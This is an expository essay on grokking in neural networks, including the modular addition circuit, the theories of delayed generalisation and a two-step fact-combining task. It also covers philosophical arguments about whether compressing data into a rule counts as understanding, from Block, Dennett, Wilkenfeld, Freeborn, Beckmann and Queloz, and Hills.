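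Near the critical size, the two circuits might also end up equally strong, and the network would then get only some of the unseen sums right. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. The theory allows for it but doesn't require it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly ended up in this state. One reached 83 per cent accuracy. In another run, accuracy stayed at about 55 per cent for 10 million passes through the data before rising to 100 per cent.

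These experiments don't give a single critical size. Some networks that had already generalised got about 70 per cent of the unseen sums right after further training on a subset of 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network that started from scratch needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. Both figures are far above the equivalent for a programmer, since the Python rule is shorter than a list of answers from the eleventh sum onwards. The amount of data needed to make a rule worthwhile depends on how compactly the rule can be written in the system that runs it.

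The biggest gap in the theory is that it relies on weight decay, and Prieto and colleagues showed that networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has some other effect that favours general circuits, and they regard their account as one part of the explanation. Their successful predictions are good evidence for that part.

### What sets the length of the delay

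Varma and colleagues could not explain why general circuits develop more slowly. Research from 2026 has made some progress on the related question of how long the delay lasts.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats grokking as a race between learning the rule and memorising the examples. Song and Ye measured how long networks of different sizes took to learn division, and how long they took to memorise the same amount of random data. Memorising became much slower as the data filled more of a network's capacity. According to their fitted formula, data that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes to memorise, and data that fills half of it takes about 3,100.

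Small networks often learned to divide before they could have memorised the examples, and showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise everything. In larger networks, memorising was quicker than learning to divide and came first. The delay began at roughly the network size where memorising and learning to divide took equally long, although the match wasn't exact.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, look at what happens after a network has memorised its examples. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a roughly constant fraction at each step, so the delay depends on how far they have to shrink. In their formula, it is proportional to

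log(W₁ / W₂) / (learning rate × weight decay),

where W₁ is the total squared weight when the network has just memorised its examples, W₂ is the total once it has generalised, and the learning rate is the size of each training step. Doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay. In their experiments, W₁ was between 7.5 and 28.5 times W₂. Because of the logarithm, going from the lower ratio to the higher one makes the delay only about two-thirds longer.

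The results of 293 training runs fitted these relationships well. Truong and colleagues used the formula to predict the delay in individual runs and were off by 35 per cent on average. In 15 runs on a different task, the total weight was higher at the end than at the point of memorisation, and there was no delay, as the theory predicts.

The formula covers only training with regularisation, but the delay can have other causes. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can create or remove it by changing the size of the starting weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a simple model that groks without regularisation and without the rounding problem that Prieto and colleagues identified. Leon (2026) reviews the competing accounts in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, finds no unified explanation, and suggests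 that some of the accounts may describe the same process at different levels.

The influence of the learning rate and weight decay is one more reason not to treat the delay as evidence of understanding.

### Whether the late jump marks the acquisition of a rule

A late jump in accuracy can have much more mundane causes than a network coming to understand its task, though people often describe the jump as the moment of understanding. Filan, introducing a podcast interview with Varma, says that networks at first memorise their data and then "suddenly switch to understanding the 'real' solution".

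Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, produced a late jump in test accuracy in a system that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it to match another system of the same kind with fixed weights, and counted an answer as right if its error was below a threshold. The errors on the training and test examples both shrank smoothly during training, but the test error stayed larger. By their formula, with 1,000 inputs and about 1,100 training examples, the average squared error late in training is about 380 times larger on the test examples than on the training examples. The training error therefore fell below the threshold long before the test error did. Test accuracy jumped when the test error finally fell below it, even though nothing special happened inside the system at that point.

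Levi and colleagues conclude that such a jump may be an artefact of how researchers measure accuracy, and need not be a transition to "understanding". Their system learned the right rule, since its weights came to match the ones it was copying, but it did so gradually. In the addition network, the accuracy measure explains only part of the jump.

Varma and colleagues produced a late jump in a simulation that contained no rule. They wrote two lookup tables in advance, one with right answers to both the training and the test examples, and the other with right answers to the training examples but wrong answers to the test examples. Training only adjusted how much each table contributed to the output. When the fully correct table needed smaller weights but started to contribute more slowly, the simulation showed the usual delayed improvement. A late jump can therefore occur when one lookup table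 replaces another. The evidence that the addition network learned a rule comes from its weights and from the ablations.

### Grokking in two-step reasoning

The next experiments are about combining facts. Someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle, and that Michelle was born in 1964, can work out when Barack's wife was born. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts of this kind and on many conclusions that each combined two of them. They left 5 per cent of the facts out of every conclusion in the training data, so the network was trained on those facts only individually.

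The network had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that stage it got at most 9 per cent of the unseen conclusions right, even when they drew on facts it had already used in other conclusions. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all the unseen conclusions that drew on those facts right. Even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to draw conclusions from facts it had seen only on their own.

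Wang and colleagues traced both results to the circuit. The lower layers look up the first fact and produce "Michelle", and the upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth. Each set of layers needs its own copy of the facts. Training gives the upper layers only the facts that appear as the second step of some conclusion, so those layers can't look up the others.

The same layout explains why the network ends up using the general circuit. In the main experiment, the training data contained 7.2 conclusions for every fact that the network could use to derive them. Memorising everything would have meant storing about 312,000 items, while the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or about 80,000 items. At a ratio of 18, the network got 96.7 per cent of the unseen conclusions right before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more facts and conclusions at the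 same ratio made no such difference.

The circuit is a compact replacement for a list of conclusions, but not a general ability to combine facts. The network had learned some facts that were kept out of the conclusions it trained on, and it could not apply the circuit to them. In a related experiment, networks that had to compare two people's ages succeeded with facts they had seen only in isolation. The comparison circuit looks up both facts in the same layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of them. Networks generalised late on both tasks, and only examining the circuits showed how far that generalisation would extend.

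He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, repeated the two-step task with a transformer that reuses the same weights in different layers, so it does not need two copies. It eventually learned to use the facts it had seen only on their own. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 training steps, and over the next 200,000 it began to produce the right intermediate answer, such as "Michelle", for those facts as well. Its final answers took about a million steps to become reliable.

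The researchers then trained another network with extra questions that used each of those facts in both the first and the second position. Within 300,000 steps, it answered in the same way, with the right intermediate answer in its middle layers whenever its final answer was correct. He and colleagues conclude that networks develop this way of reasoning early, for the facts they have often had to combine, and that further training only extends it to the rest. If so, the network acquires the rule before the late jump. The evidence is less complete than for the addition network because it consists mainly of reading intermediate answers from the layers.

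They also found late generalisation without the circuit when they added questions that used the facts only in the second position. Accuracy on unseen conclusions still rose late, but the middle layers did not produce the right intermediate answer. Nobody could have distinguished this network from one with the two-step circuit by the learning curve alone.

When the researchers trained the networks on 2,000 new facts, the network without the circuit memorised them but couldn't combine them with facts it had learned earlier. Networks with the circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step in reaching a conclusion, but using it as the second step required either another long period of training or many more examples involving the new facts. A person who can work out when someone's wife was born would need to hear a new date of birth only once to use it as that second step.

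He and colleagues tested only transformers that reuse their weights, and only a few ways of adding questions. Within those limits, their results are evidence against treating even the right circuit as full mastery of the rule. No comparable test exists for the addition network, because it cannot take in a new number.

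## Whether compressing data into a rule amounts to understanding

A lookup table can answer every question in its range correctly, but most people would not say it understands the answers. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) turns this reaction into an argument. Block imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of an hour or less in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

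When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the user's next sentence, it keeps only the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

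Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity, so if it isn't intelligent, intelligence must also depend on how a system produces its replies. Block points out that people already judge each other this way. If Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, nobody who knows this thinks he is good at chess.

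Block allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from human ones. He rules out only one way of producing replies.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, its table would have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is arguing about what intelligence is. Scott Aaronson puts more weight on size in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), stressing that the resources such a table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. One could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without this exponential growth.

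Block replies that anyone who accepts that definition has already conceded his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also doubts that compactness is enough. A computer that tracked every particle in a philosopher's body could work out what the philosopher would type next by solving the same equations over and over, without a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks it would be computing the paths of particles, not doing philosophy. Fewer people share this intuition than the one about the table, and Block states it more tentatively.

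A table of all the sums modulo 113 fits easily on a cheap chip, so its size is no reason to deny that it understands addition.

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses Block's machine to criticise a 2023 study by Microsoft researchers. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 a wide range of new tasks, some based on psychological research, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objects that such tests work for children and crows partly because scientists already know that the brains of children and crows resemble those of adult humans. Nobody knows this about a language model. In principle, someone could also extend Block's table to cover all the tasks in the study. He therefore wants researchers to look at what happens inside the networks.

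Examining how a network works can weaken the case that it understands. When an unfinished sentence says that John and Mary went shopping and John then handed a bottle of milk to someone, the early language model GPT-2 Small fills in Mary as the recipient. Researchers traced this to a circuit that finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. Grzankowski considers this mechanical pattern matching rather than competence with language, because no step in the procedure concerns who gives what to whom. He is more impressed by a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which apparently built an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves.

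The circuit in GPT-2 Small is a short rule that works for any pair of names, not a lookup table, but Grzankowski still thinks it is the wrong kind of process. Ruling out a lookup table therefore doesn't settle which other ways of producing answers amount to understanding.

### Getting more from less

One family of answers is that a system understands its subject when it gets a lot of information out of a little. The philosopher of science Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts people have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher, in papers from 1981 and 1989, emphasised reusing a few patterns of argument to derive many different conclusions. Freeborn gives the example of Newton's laws, which cover both cannonballs and planets.

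On this view, which philosophers call unificationism, someone with only the table of sums must accept 12,769 separate facts, while someone with the rule can derive them all in the same way. Freeborn adds a test from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis. In a unified theory, evidence for one part also supports the others, whereas a "monstrous" theory is a list of unrelated claims. While the addition network was memorising, its answers were monstrous, because each depended mainly on its own training example. Once the network relied on the circuit, it computed all its answers by the same procedure.

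The mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity*, defends the thesis that "comprehension is compression". He treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the observations, and he measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest such program, regardless of how long it takes to run.

Chaitin traces the idea to the philosopher Leibniz, who saw in 1686 that a rule can fit anything if it is complicated enough. *Epistemology as Information Theory* states that any finite set of facts has a theory with exactly as many bits as the facts, so a theory succeeds only if it is much shorter. By that standard, the full table of sums does not explain addition, because it is as long as the data.

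In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses compression to answer the different question of when a pattern is real. He considers pictures of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some stray dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is shorter. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so ten stray dots add only about 100 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

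He also explains why naming pictures doesn't compress them overall. Someone could name one of the pictures "F" and send it as a single letter, but a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long.

By Dennett's test, the table of sums contained a real pattern before any network trained on it. The test doesn't show who or what understands the pattern. Dennett applies it to beliefs, and argues that a pattern in a person's observable behaviour justifies calling them a believer. Block and Grzankowski would want to know what produces the behaviour.

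### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, claims that understanding consists in compression. He starts with his logic students, who may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can right after cramming for an exam, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps. He has never memorised the derivation and doesn't need to, because he can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. He also recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

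Wilkenfeld's definition compares two people. One person understands something better than another does, in a given context, to the extent that

- the first person has a representation of it, and a process for using that representation, which together can generate more information about it;
- this information is of a kind that is useful in the context, and includes at least some higher-order information about what is relevant there; and
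- the information comes from an accurate representation with a shorter description length.

Generating more information from an equally long description counts as better understanding, and so does generating the same information from a shorter one.

The definition covers only persons, and Wilkenfeld regards understanding as a mental state. If the definition applied to any system, the clearest comparison would be between the addition network before and after it generalised. At first the network could reliably answer only the sums it had trained on. Later it could answer every sum, and measurements on similar networks suggest that its weights had become easier to compress. Under the extended definition, the network would then understand addition better after generalising, because it would be generating more information from a shorter description.

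Comparing the finished network with a complete table is harder. Both give the same answers, so the comparison depends on which has the shorter description, and the network's raw weights take about 80 times as many bits as the table. A fair count has to include both the network's representation, which is the position of each number on five circles, and its process, which is everything else in the network. If only the representation counted, the table's entries could also be moved into the process, much as Dennett's one-letter name leaves the picture in a codebook. Nobody has worked out the shortest description of the network's procedure. The definition gives a clearer result for the small division networks that generalised without having enough room to memorise their examples.

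Whether the network counts as understanding also depends on the context. If all that matters is getting sums right, the network generates all the useful information. In a mathematics lesson, useful information would include the fact that subtraction undoes addition, which the network cannot express. It also cannot indicate which information is relevant, because it outputs only one number. Wilkenfeld accepts this dependence on context. He thinks the same person may count as understanding logic when the question is whether to pass them as a student, but not when a university is choosing the head of its logic programme.

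Wilkenfeld's account does not require anyone to give up memorised answers. He knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart but still understands multiplication, because he can also work out the answers by repeated addition. Similarly, the network could have understood addition without losing its stored answers, as long as they no longer overrode the circuit's output.

### Zip files and photographs of cows

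Hardly anyone would say that a zip file of the table of sums understands addition, so compression alone does not seem to be enough for understanding. Zip programs replace repeated stretches of data with pointers to earlier occurrences. Each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place, so the program can store nearly all of a row as a single pointer. The resulting file is a small fraction of the table's original size and much smaller than the network. It relies on a real regularity and can restore every sum without error.

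Wilkenfeld responds to examples like this by counting only compression that a person could use. A computer can store a proof by recording which strings of symbols repeat, but people can't remember proofs that way. He uses the same idea to answer an objection to unificationism. Logicians can build all of standard logic from one connective, which means "not both". The resulting system is more unified than the usual ones but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld's explanation is that most people can learn it only by brute memorisation.

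This requirement excludes the zip file, but it also excludes the addition network. The network adds 55 and 71 by summing five cosines for each of 113 possible answers, and people don't add that way. If Block is right about the Martians, an unfamiliar method is not enough reason to deny that a system understands.

Wilkenfeld also argues that understanding involves applying what one has to new cases, and this point better separates the network from a zip program. A zip program given 30 per cent of the sums can return only those, whereas the network, given the same share, eventually produced all of them.

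Success on new cases is still not enough for understanding. Suppose an image classifier trains on 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. In 980 of them, the cow is on grass or the camel is on sand. Listing the labels takes 1,000 bits. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" needs 20 exceptions at about ten bits each, so the total is not much more than 200 bits. This is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, and it will give the right label for most new photographs from the same places. But a network that uses this rule will label a cow on a beach as a camel.

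Freeborn thinks a classifier like this has compressed the noise in its data and missed the signal. He thinks understanding requires compressing regularities that would persist in other data about the same subject. Researchers can check for this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the background, and seeing whether the answer stays the same. But what shouldn't matter depends on the question. Someone using the photographs to map grassland would need the background and could ignore the cow.

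This objection works against the general principle that compression is understanding, but not against the addition network. Researchers can test the network on every possible sum, so no unusual cases are left on which a shortcut might fail.

### The pocket calculator

A pocket calculator passes all of these tests. It can add numbers nobody has entered before, and its rule is correct and very compact. A standard circuit for adding binary numbers uses five logic gates per digit, so 35 gates can add any two numbers up to 127. A few more can subtract 113 when the total reaches 113. The network needs about 226,700 weights and can't take any number above 112. If understanding required only a compact and correct rule, the calculator would understand addition better than the network does, yet few people would say that a calculator understands addition at all.

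Block's complaint about the conversation machine doesn't explain this, because that machine's programmers had thought of each reply in advance, whereas a calculator's designers have never thought about most of the sums it will do.

As with the mileage counter, defenders of the network can reply that it found its own rule and the calculator didn't. Block gives this some support when he says that if people build an intelligent machine by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence will be the machine's own. Grzankowski draws a similar contrast, based on the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the temperature changes, and it controls the boiler because an engineer chose it for that job. But when an animal learns to reach up for fruit, the internal state that triggers the movement gets its role through the animal's own learning.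 Grzankowski thinks machine learning could make some networks more like the animal than like the thermostat.

The addition network fits this description fairly well. Nanda and colleagues did not choose its waves, and they had to analyze the network's inner workings to discover them. But how much a system finds for itself is a matter of degree. Freeborn describes two versions of a network that learns from Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fits curves to the planet's positions in the sky. In the other, Freeborn built in the assumption that planets move in ellipses around the Sun, so training only had to find the right numbers. It put the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how stretched the ellipse is, at about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn says this network has a genuine but conditional understanding of the orbit, though he admits that how much credit the learned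 part deserves is debatable.

Freeborn and Wilkenfeld both think understanding comes in degrees, and one might say the calculator has very little of it. But if compression is the measure, the calculator understands more than the network. Ranking the network higher would require a different measure.

Freeborn's history of astronomy suggests that understanding may come in degrees, deepening as people derive rules from more general ones. Kepler derived Brahe's observations from ellipses, Newton derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, and Gauss found a more general reason for the form of that law. Each explained a regularity that had previously just been a fact. By this measure, the calculator and the network both understand little, because neither derives its rule from anything more general.

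The remaining option is to accept that the calculator understands addition a little. This is consistent, and it avoids the need to find a difference between the two systems. But it makes the claim that the network understands addition much less interesting, because thousands of passes through the training data would have given the network only the kind of understanding that a calculator has without any training.

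### The same weights on an untrained machine

Suppose someone copies the network's trained weights onto a second machine that has never trained on anything. The copy gives the same answers by the same steps, and removing one of the five frequencies does the same damage, even though the second machine did not find the rule.

If the copy understands addition, then a system can understand a rule without having found it, and the calculator can't be excluded because of its origins. If the copy doesn't understand addition, then understanding makes no difference to what the two machines do with those weights, and a user deciding whether to rely on one of them would have no reason to care which one had it. Almost everyone who uses a trained network is using a copy, since companies train a model once and then load the weights onto many machines.

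A defender can reply that the history belongs to the weights, not the machine. Copied weights have their values because training shaped them, just as a photocopy of a proof still contains the work of the mathematician who found it. This reply covers ordinary copies, but not the case where an engineer works out the same weights by hand or a random number generator happens to produce them. Two files would then be identical, yet only one would give a machine understanding. Someone could accept that result, but would have to explain why the history matters when it makes no difference to how the machine works.

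Block's own position suggests that whether a machine is intelligent doesn't depend only on its history. He notes that the conversations in his machine could in principle arise by chance, without programmers, and he doesn't think this would make the machine intelligent. He also says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which is a fact about how it works now, although he admits he can't say much about what this richness is.

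A person who lost the ability to learn anything new could still understand addition, so the calculator's inability to learn doesn't by itself show that it lacks understanding. The trained weights don't contain the ability to learn either. That ability depends on the training program, which could just as well run on a network with random weights that can't add.

It seems better to treat the network's history as evidence. Before anyone examined its weights, its success on some 8,900 sums outside its training data was a good reason to think it had a general procedure. Once researchers have found the procedure, they no longer need the history to show that it is there, and a copy of the network has the same procedure.

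### Subjects with no short rule

If understanding is compression, it should be impossible to understand something that can't be compressed. A person with an extraordinary memory could learn a table whose 12,769 answers were random numbers instead of sums, and there would be no rule to miss. It seems natural to say that this person knows the whole table but that there is nothing in it to understand, which fits the view that understanding requires compression.

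Chaitin argues that mathematics contains facts that cannot be compressed into a shorter theory. One of his examples is Omega, the probability that a randomly chosen computer program will eventually stop. Its binary digits have definite values, but a theory can yield many of them only if it is about as long as those digits. *The Halting Probability Omega* describes such facts as lawless. Chaitin concludes that mathematics is not fully comprehensible.

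Understanding a single event is harder to explain as compression. When Wilkenfeld comes home late and says that a meeting ran long, his six-year-old daughter understands why he is late. She knows one cause and one effect, and she may have no general ideas about meetings from which to work out anything else. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition is only meant for comparing how well people understand something. His spouse, who has been stuck in meetings before, can infer what might have made this one run long and how he felt about it, and so understands his lateness better. That is plausible, but he allows that the daughter may have some understanding too. If she does, compression may explain why one person understands more than another without being necessary for every case of understanding.

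Some one-off events do allow a kind of compression. Wilkenfeld had forgotten who Archduke Franz Ferdinand was, but he remembered that the archduke's assassination had started the First World War. From this he correctly inferred that the victim was important and that the killers were foreigners. Even so, a historian usually understands the war better than a beginner because the historian knows more facts and more connections between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the things people try to understand seem more structured and interconnected than the things they merely know. *Compressing Graphs* tries to account for both compression and interconnection by modeling what a person understands as a graph, a set of items with links between them, which can also be compressed.

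Freeborn takes the middle position that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. He is defining a limited notion, which he calls systematic understanding, rather than everything people mean by the word, so the daughter is not a counterexample. On his account, memorisation involves no compression at all, because the amount a system must store grows with the number of examples rather than with the complexity of the subject.

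The network's size is also less of a problem when we look at growth. The memorising circuits that Varma and colleagues studied needed more weight as the number of sums increased, while the general ones did not. A complete table can't grow on the same circle, but we can compare it with the network on a larger one. With ten times as many numbers, the table would have a hundred times as many entries. The parts of the network that handle individual numbers would need only about ten times as many weights, and the written rule would be one digit longer.

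Freeborn regards the addition network as an especially clear case of a system that has come to understand the structure of its task, though he sees no sign that it understands arithmetic in general. He also requires that a system compress stable regularities and not accidents of its data. This excludes the classifier that relies on backgrounds, but not the calculator, because the calculator's rule holds for every number it can take. Anyone who wants to exclude the calculator needs a condition about something other than how short and reliable its rule is.

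## Grasping, explaining and applying as conditions on understanding

The pocket calculator's rule is true, general and very short, so a condition that excludes the calculator can't be about the rule alone. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and related states, have proposed several further conditions for people, partly because someone can have the right explanation and still seem not to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Duncan Pritchard, in which a person learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity makes the tides rise and fall. The person knows why there are tides, but Pritchard expects them to keep asking questions, because they don't yet see how the moon could have that effect.

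### What a person with a true explanation may lack

Philosophers usually say that this person has not grasped the explanation. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information, which leaves open what grasping is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm's answer is that people take in something like a map of what depends on what. Each point on the map can take different values, and a person who has taken it in properly can work out how changing one would affect the others. This is why good mechanics can make sense of engines they have never seen. For 55 + 71 = 13, the map would contain the two numbers, the size of the circle and the answer. Someone who grasps it can say how the answer would change if any of the other three did.

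Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, proposes instead that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa doubt that grasping takes any special ability. Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires the ability to get the colour right when the light changes.

Another condition is truth. Conspiracy theorists can feel strongly that everything makes sense, but most philosophers would not say that they understand the events. Catherine Elgin denies that understanding has to consist of truths. Copernicus wrongly believed that the planets move in circles, but Elgin thinks he understood their motion better than his predecessors did. Scientists also use models they know to be false, such as frictionless planes. Defenders of the truth condition reply that the false parts of such a model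 do not provide the understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* treats the question separately for understanding why something is so and for understanding a whole subject, where a few false beliefs may matter less.

Strevens and Khalifa both tie understanding to having a correct explanation. Strevens adds that the person must grasp it. Khalifa thinks that the ordinary scientific process of testing explanations, ruling out the bad ones and settling on the well-supported ones provides all the abilities that understanding requires.

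The last of these conditions is that understanding must not depend on luck. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose history book is full of errors about the Comanche, and whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. He thinks this reader could understand the subject. Grimm disagrees because he takes understanding to be a kind of knowledge, which this kind of luck rules out.

Pritchard's view lies in between. Suppose a house burned down because of faulty wiring, and every available source but one gives a plausible but false account of the fire. Pritchard holds that a person who happens to consult the one good source can understand why the house burned down, but does not know why, because they could easily have picked a bad source. He also holds that a person who is told a story meant to deceive them does not understand, even if the story happens to be true.

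### Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the inner workings of language models can support three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before. They start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and the three kinds differ in which things are connected.

Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influences what the model writes, as well as occurring when the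 topic comes up.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can also track a changing situation. The main example is the network trained on lists of Othello moves, because a single move can flip discs all over the board. Researchers could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's internal activity almost without error. When they altered that activity to flip or erase a disc, the network proposed moves that were legal on the altered board.

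Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz call the circuit that completes repeated pairs of words an important first step, because it works equally well on any sequence, even a random one. They don't count it as principled understanding, because it doesn't embody a principle that connects facts. Their main example of principled understanding is the addition network, a toy model with one layer, which they analyse in more detail than the circuits they cite in large language models.

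### The addition circuit, condition by condition

Beckmann and Queloz claim that the addition circuit "functionally satisfies" the main conditions on explanatory understanding, which they list as explanatory connections, truth, unification and compression, grasping, and justification. "Functionally" means that the circuit does what the conditions require, whether or not anything in the network resembles a human thought. Their case is strongest for unification and compression, since one procedure replaces thousands of separate answers.

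The explanatory connections are supposed to be the angle-addition formulas. One worry is that a calculation can give the right result without giving the reason for it. Anyone can calculate how tall a flagpole is from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, the network gets 13 from cosines and sines, but the usual explanation of why 55 + 71 makes 13 doesn't involve them.

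A defender can reply that the circle captures the structure of modular addition as well as producing the answer. Moving 55 places and then 71 places around a ring of 113 is modular addition under another description, and a full turn makes no difference for the same reason that subtracting 113 makes none. This seems right about the circle but is less convincing about the five frequencies, which the network needs only because, with a single circle, the right answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours. The circuit therefore contains a structure that could explain the sum, along with parts that explain only how this network computes it.

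Having such a structure is also different from having an explanation. A child can do long division correctly by following the steps without knowing why they work. The network goes through its steps in the same way, and researchers have found nothing in it that represents one step as the reason for the next. People who think grasping consists in what a system can do will count this lack as a failing only if it affects the network's abilities.

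On the truth condition, Beckmann and Queloz point out that the formulas are true. But the condition concerns what a person takes to be the case, not the facts that make a device reliable. A sundial works only because of facts about the Earth's rotation, and nobody thinks it knows astronomy. The network has a better case than the sundial because its internal signals closely follow the cosine and sine of the sum. The match is imperfect, and the neurons only approximate the multiplications. Elgin would accept this, and a defender of the truth condition could treat the errors as too small to matter, since every answer on the circle is correct.

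Their evidence for grasping is that the network generalises to all inputs. On Grimm's account, this covers two of the three things the answer depends on. If someone changes 71 to 72, the network's answer changes to 14. But the size of the circle is fixed in the weights, and the network has no input for it.

The network does worse on Strevens's account if the explanation is the schoolbook one, that 126 is a full turn plus 13. Of the 12,769 sums, 6,328 complete a full turn and 6,441 do not. Grasping the idea of a full turn would mean being able to tell these apart. The procedure that Nanda and colleagues describe doesn't do this, because a point on the circle has the same coordinates however many turns it took to get there. Beckmann and Queloz treat this as an advantage, since the network doesn't need to work out how often 113 fits into the total. But it also means that the network can't be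 grasping the explanation most people would give, and at best grasps a different one, about directions.

They also answer the complaint about the fixed circle by distinguishing crystallised understanding, which a network acquires in training and then keeps unchanged, from fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on a new problem. The circuit has only the crystallised kind, and they think that is enough to count as understanding. People have crystallised understanding too, as when someone applies a method learnt years ago. But a person who understands how to add hours on a 12-hour clock can usually cope with a 24-hour one after a moment's thought, and that may be a large part of why others say that the person understands.

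Justification is the weakest part of the argument. Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit has a wide scope, the network uses it consistently, and it reflects a pursuit of simplicity through weight decay. Scope and consistency are easy to grant. But it was the researchers who pursued simplicity, by adding weight decay to the training program, and weight decay plays no part when the finished network adds two numbers.

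People don't choose their preference for simple explanations either, so it may not matter that someone else chose the network's. But people can apply their preference with judgement and drop a simple explanation when the evidence turns against it, while weight decay only favours small weights. When Varma and colleagues continued training networks that had learned the general rule on a few hundred correct sums, the same kind of penalty led the networks back to memorised answers. Because such a preference can favour either the rule or memorisation, depending on the number of examples, it is poor evidence that the network had a reason to accept the rule.

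Freedom from luck is not on their list, but the network meets that condition fairly well. Its random starting weights determined which frequencies it uses, but networks with other starting weights learned the same procedure. Luck mattered more in its training data, since networks given far fewer sums had not generalised by the end of the experiment. That resembles the luck of consulting the one honest source about the fire, and Pritchard thinks understanding is compatible with luck of that kind.

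### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), gives the most detailed test of whether someone has grasped an explanation. Her example is the belief that it is right to give to charity because people owe help to the very needy. A person can accept this because somebody said so, with only a dim sense of how the reason connects to the conclusion. According to Hills, people who understand have control over that connection, which they show through six abilities. The table applies these abilities to the sum 55 + 71 = 13 and the explanation that 126 is one full turn of 113 plus 13.

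| Ability | With this sum | The addition network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow someone else's explanation of why something is so | Follow a teacher who explains the full turn | No: it takes in only two numbers and an equals sign |
| 2. Explain it in one's own words | Tell a friend about the full turn | No: it only scores the numbers from 0 to 112 |
| 3. Draw the conclusion from the explanation | Get 13 from the total of 126 and a circle of 113 | In part: it gets 13, but from the two numbers and a circle it can't vary |
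| 4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar explanation | Get 14 from a total of 127 | In part: it gets every sum on this circle right, with the same limits |
| 5. Supply the explanation when told the conclusion | Say why the answer is 13 | No |
| 6. Supply a similar explanation for a similar conclusion | Say why 55 + 72 makes 14 | No |

The network earns partial credit on two abilities and fails the other four. One could object that the list measures the ability to talk, and that an animal or a person without language might also understand something. Grimm thinks understanding can be inarticulate. Linda Zagzebski's view is more demanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with workers who can tell a chick's sex without being able to say how. They may well know the sex, but it is harder to believe that someone understands the American Civil War if they can't explain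 anything about it.

Even if the first two abilities weren't required, the network would still lack the fifth. A mechanic who can't speak could show this ability by pointing to the worn part that stopped the engine. The network can't do anything comparable, because it only computes an answer from a pair of numbers and can't start from an answer and identify what produced it.

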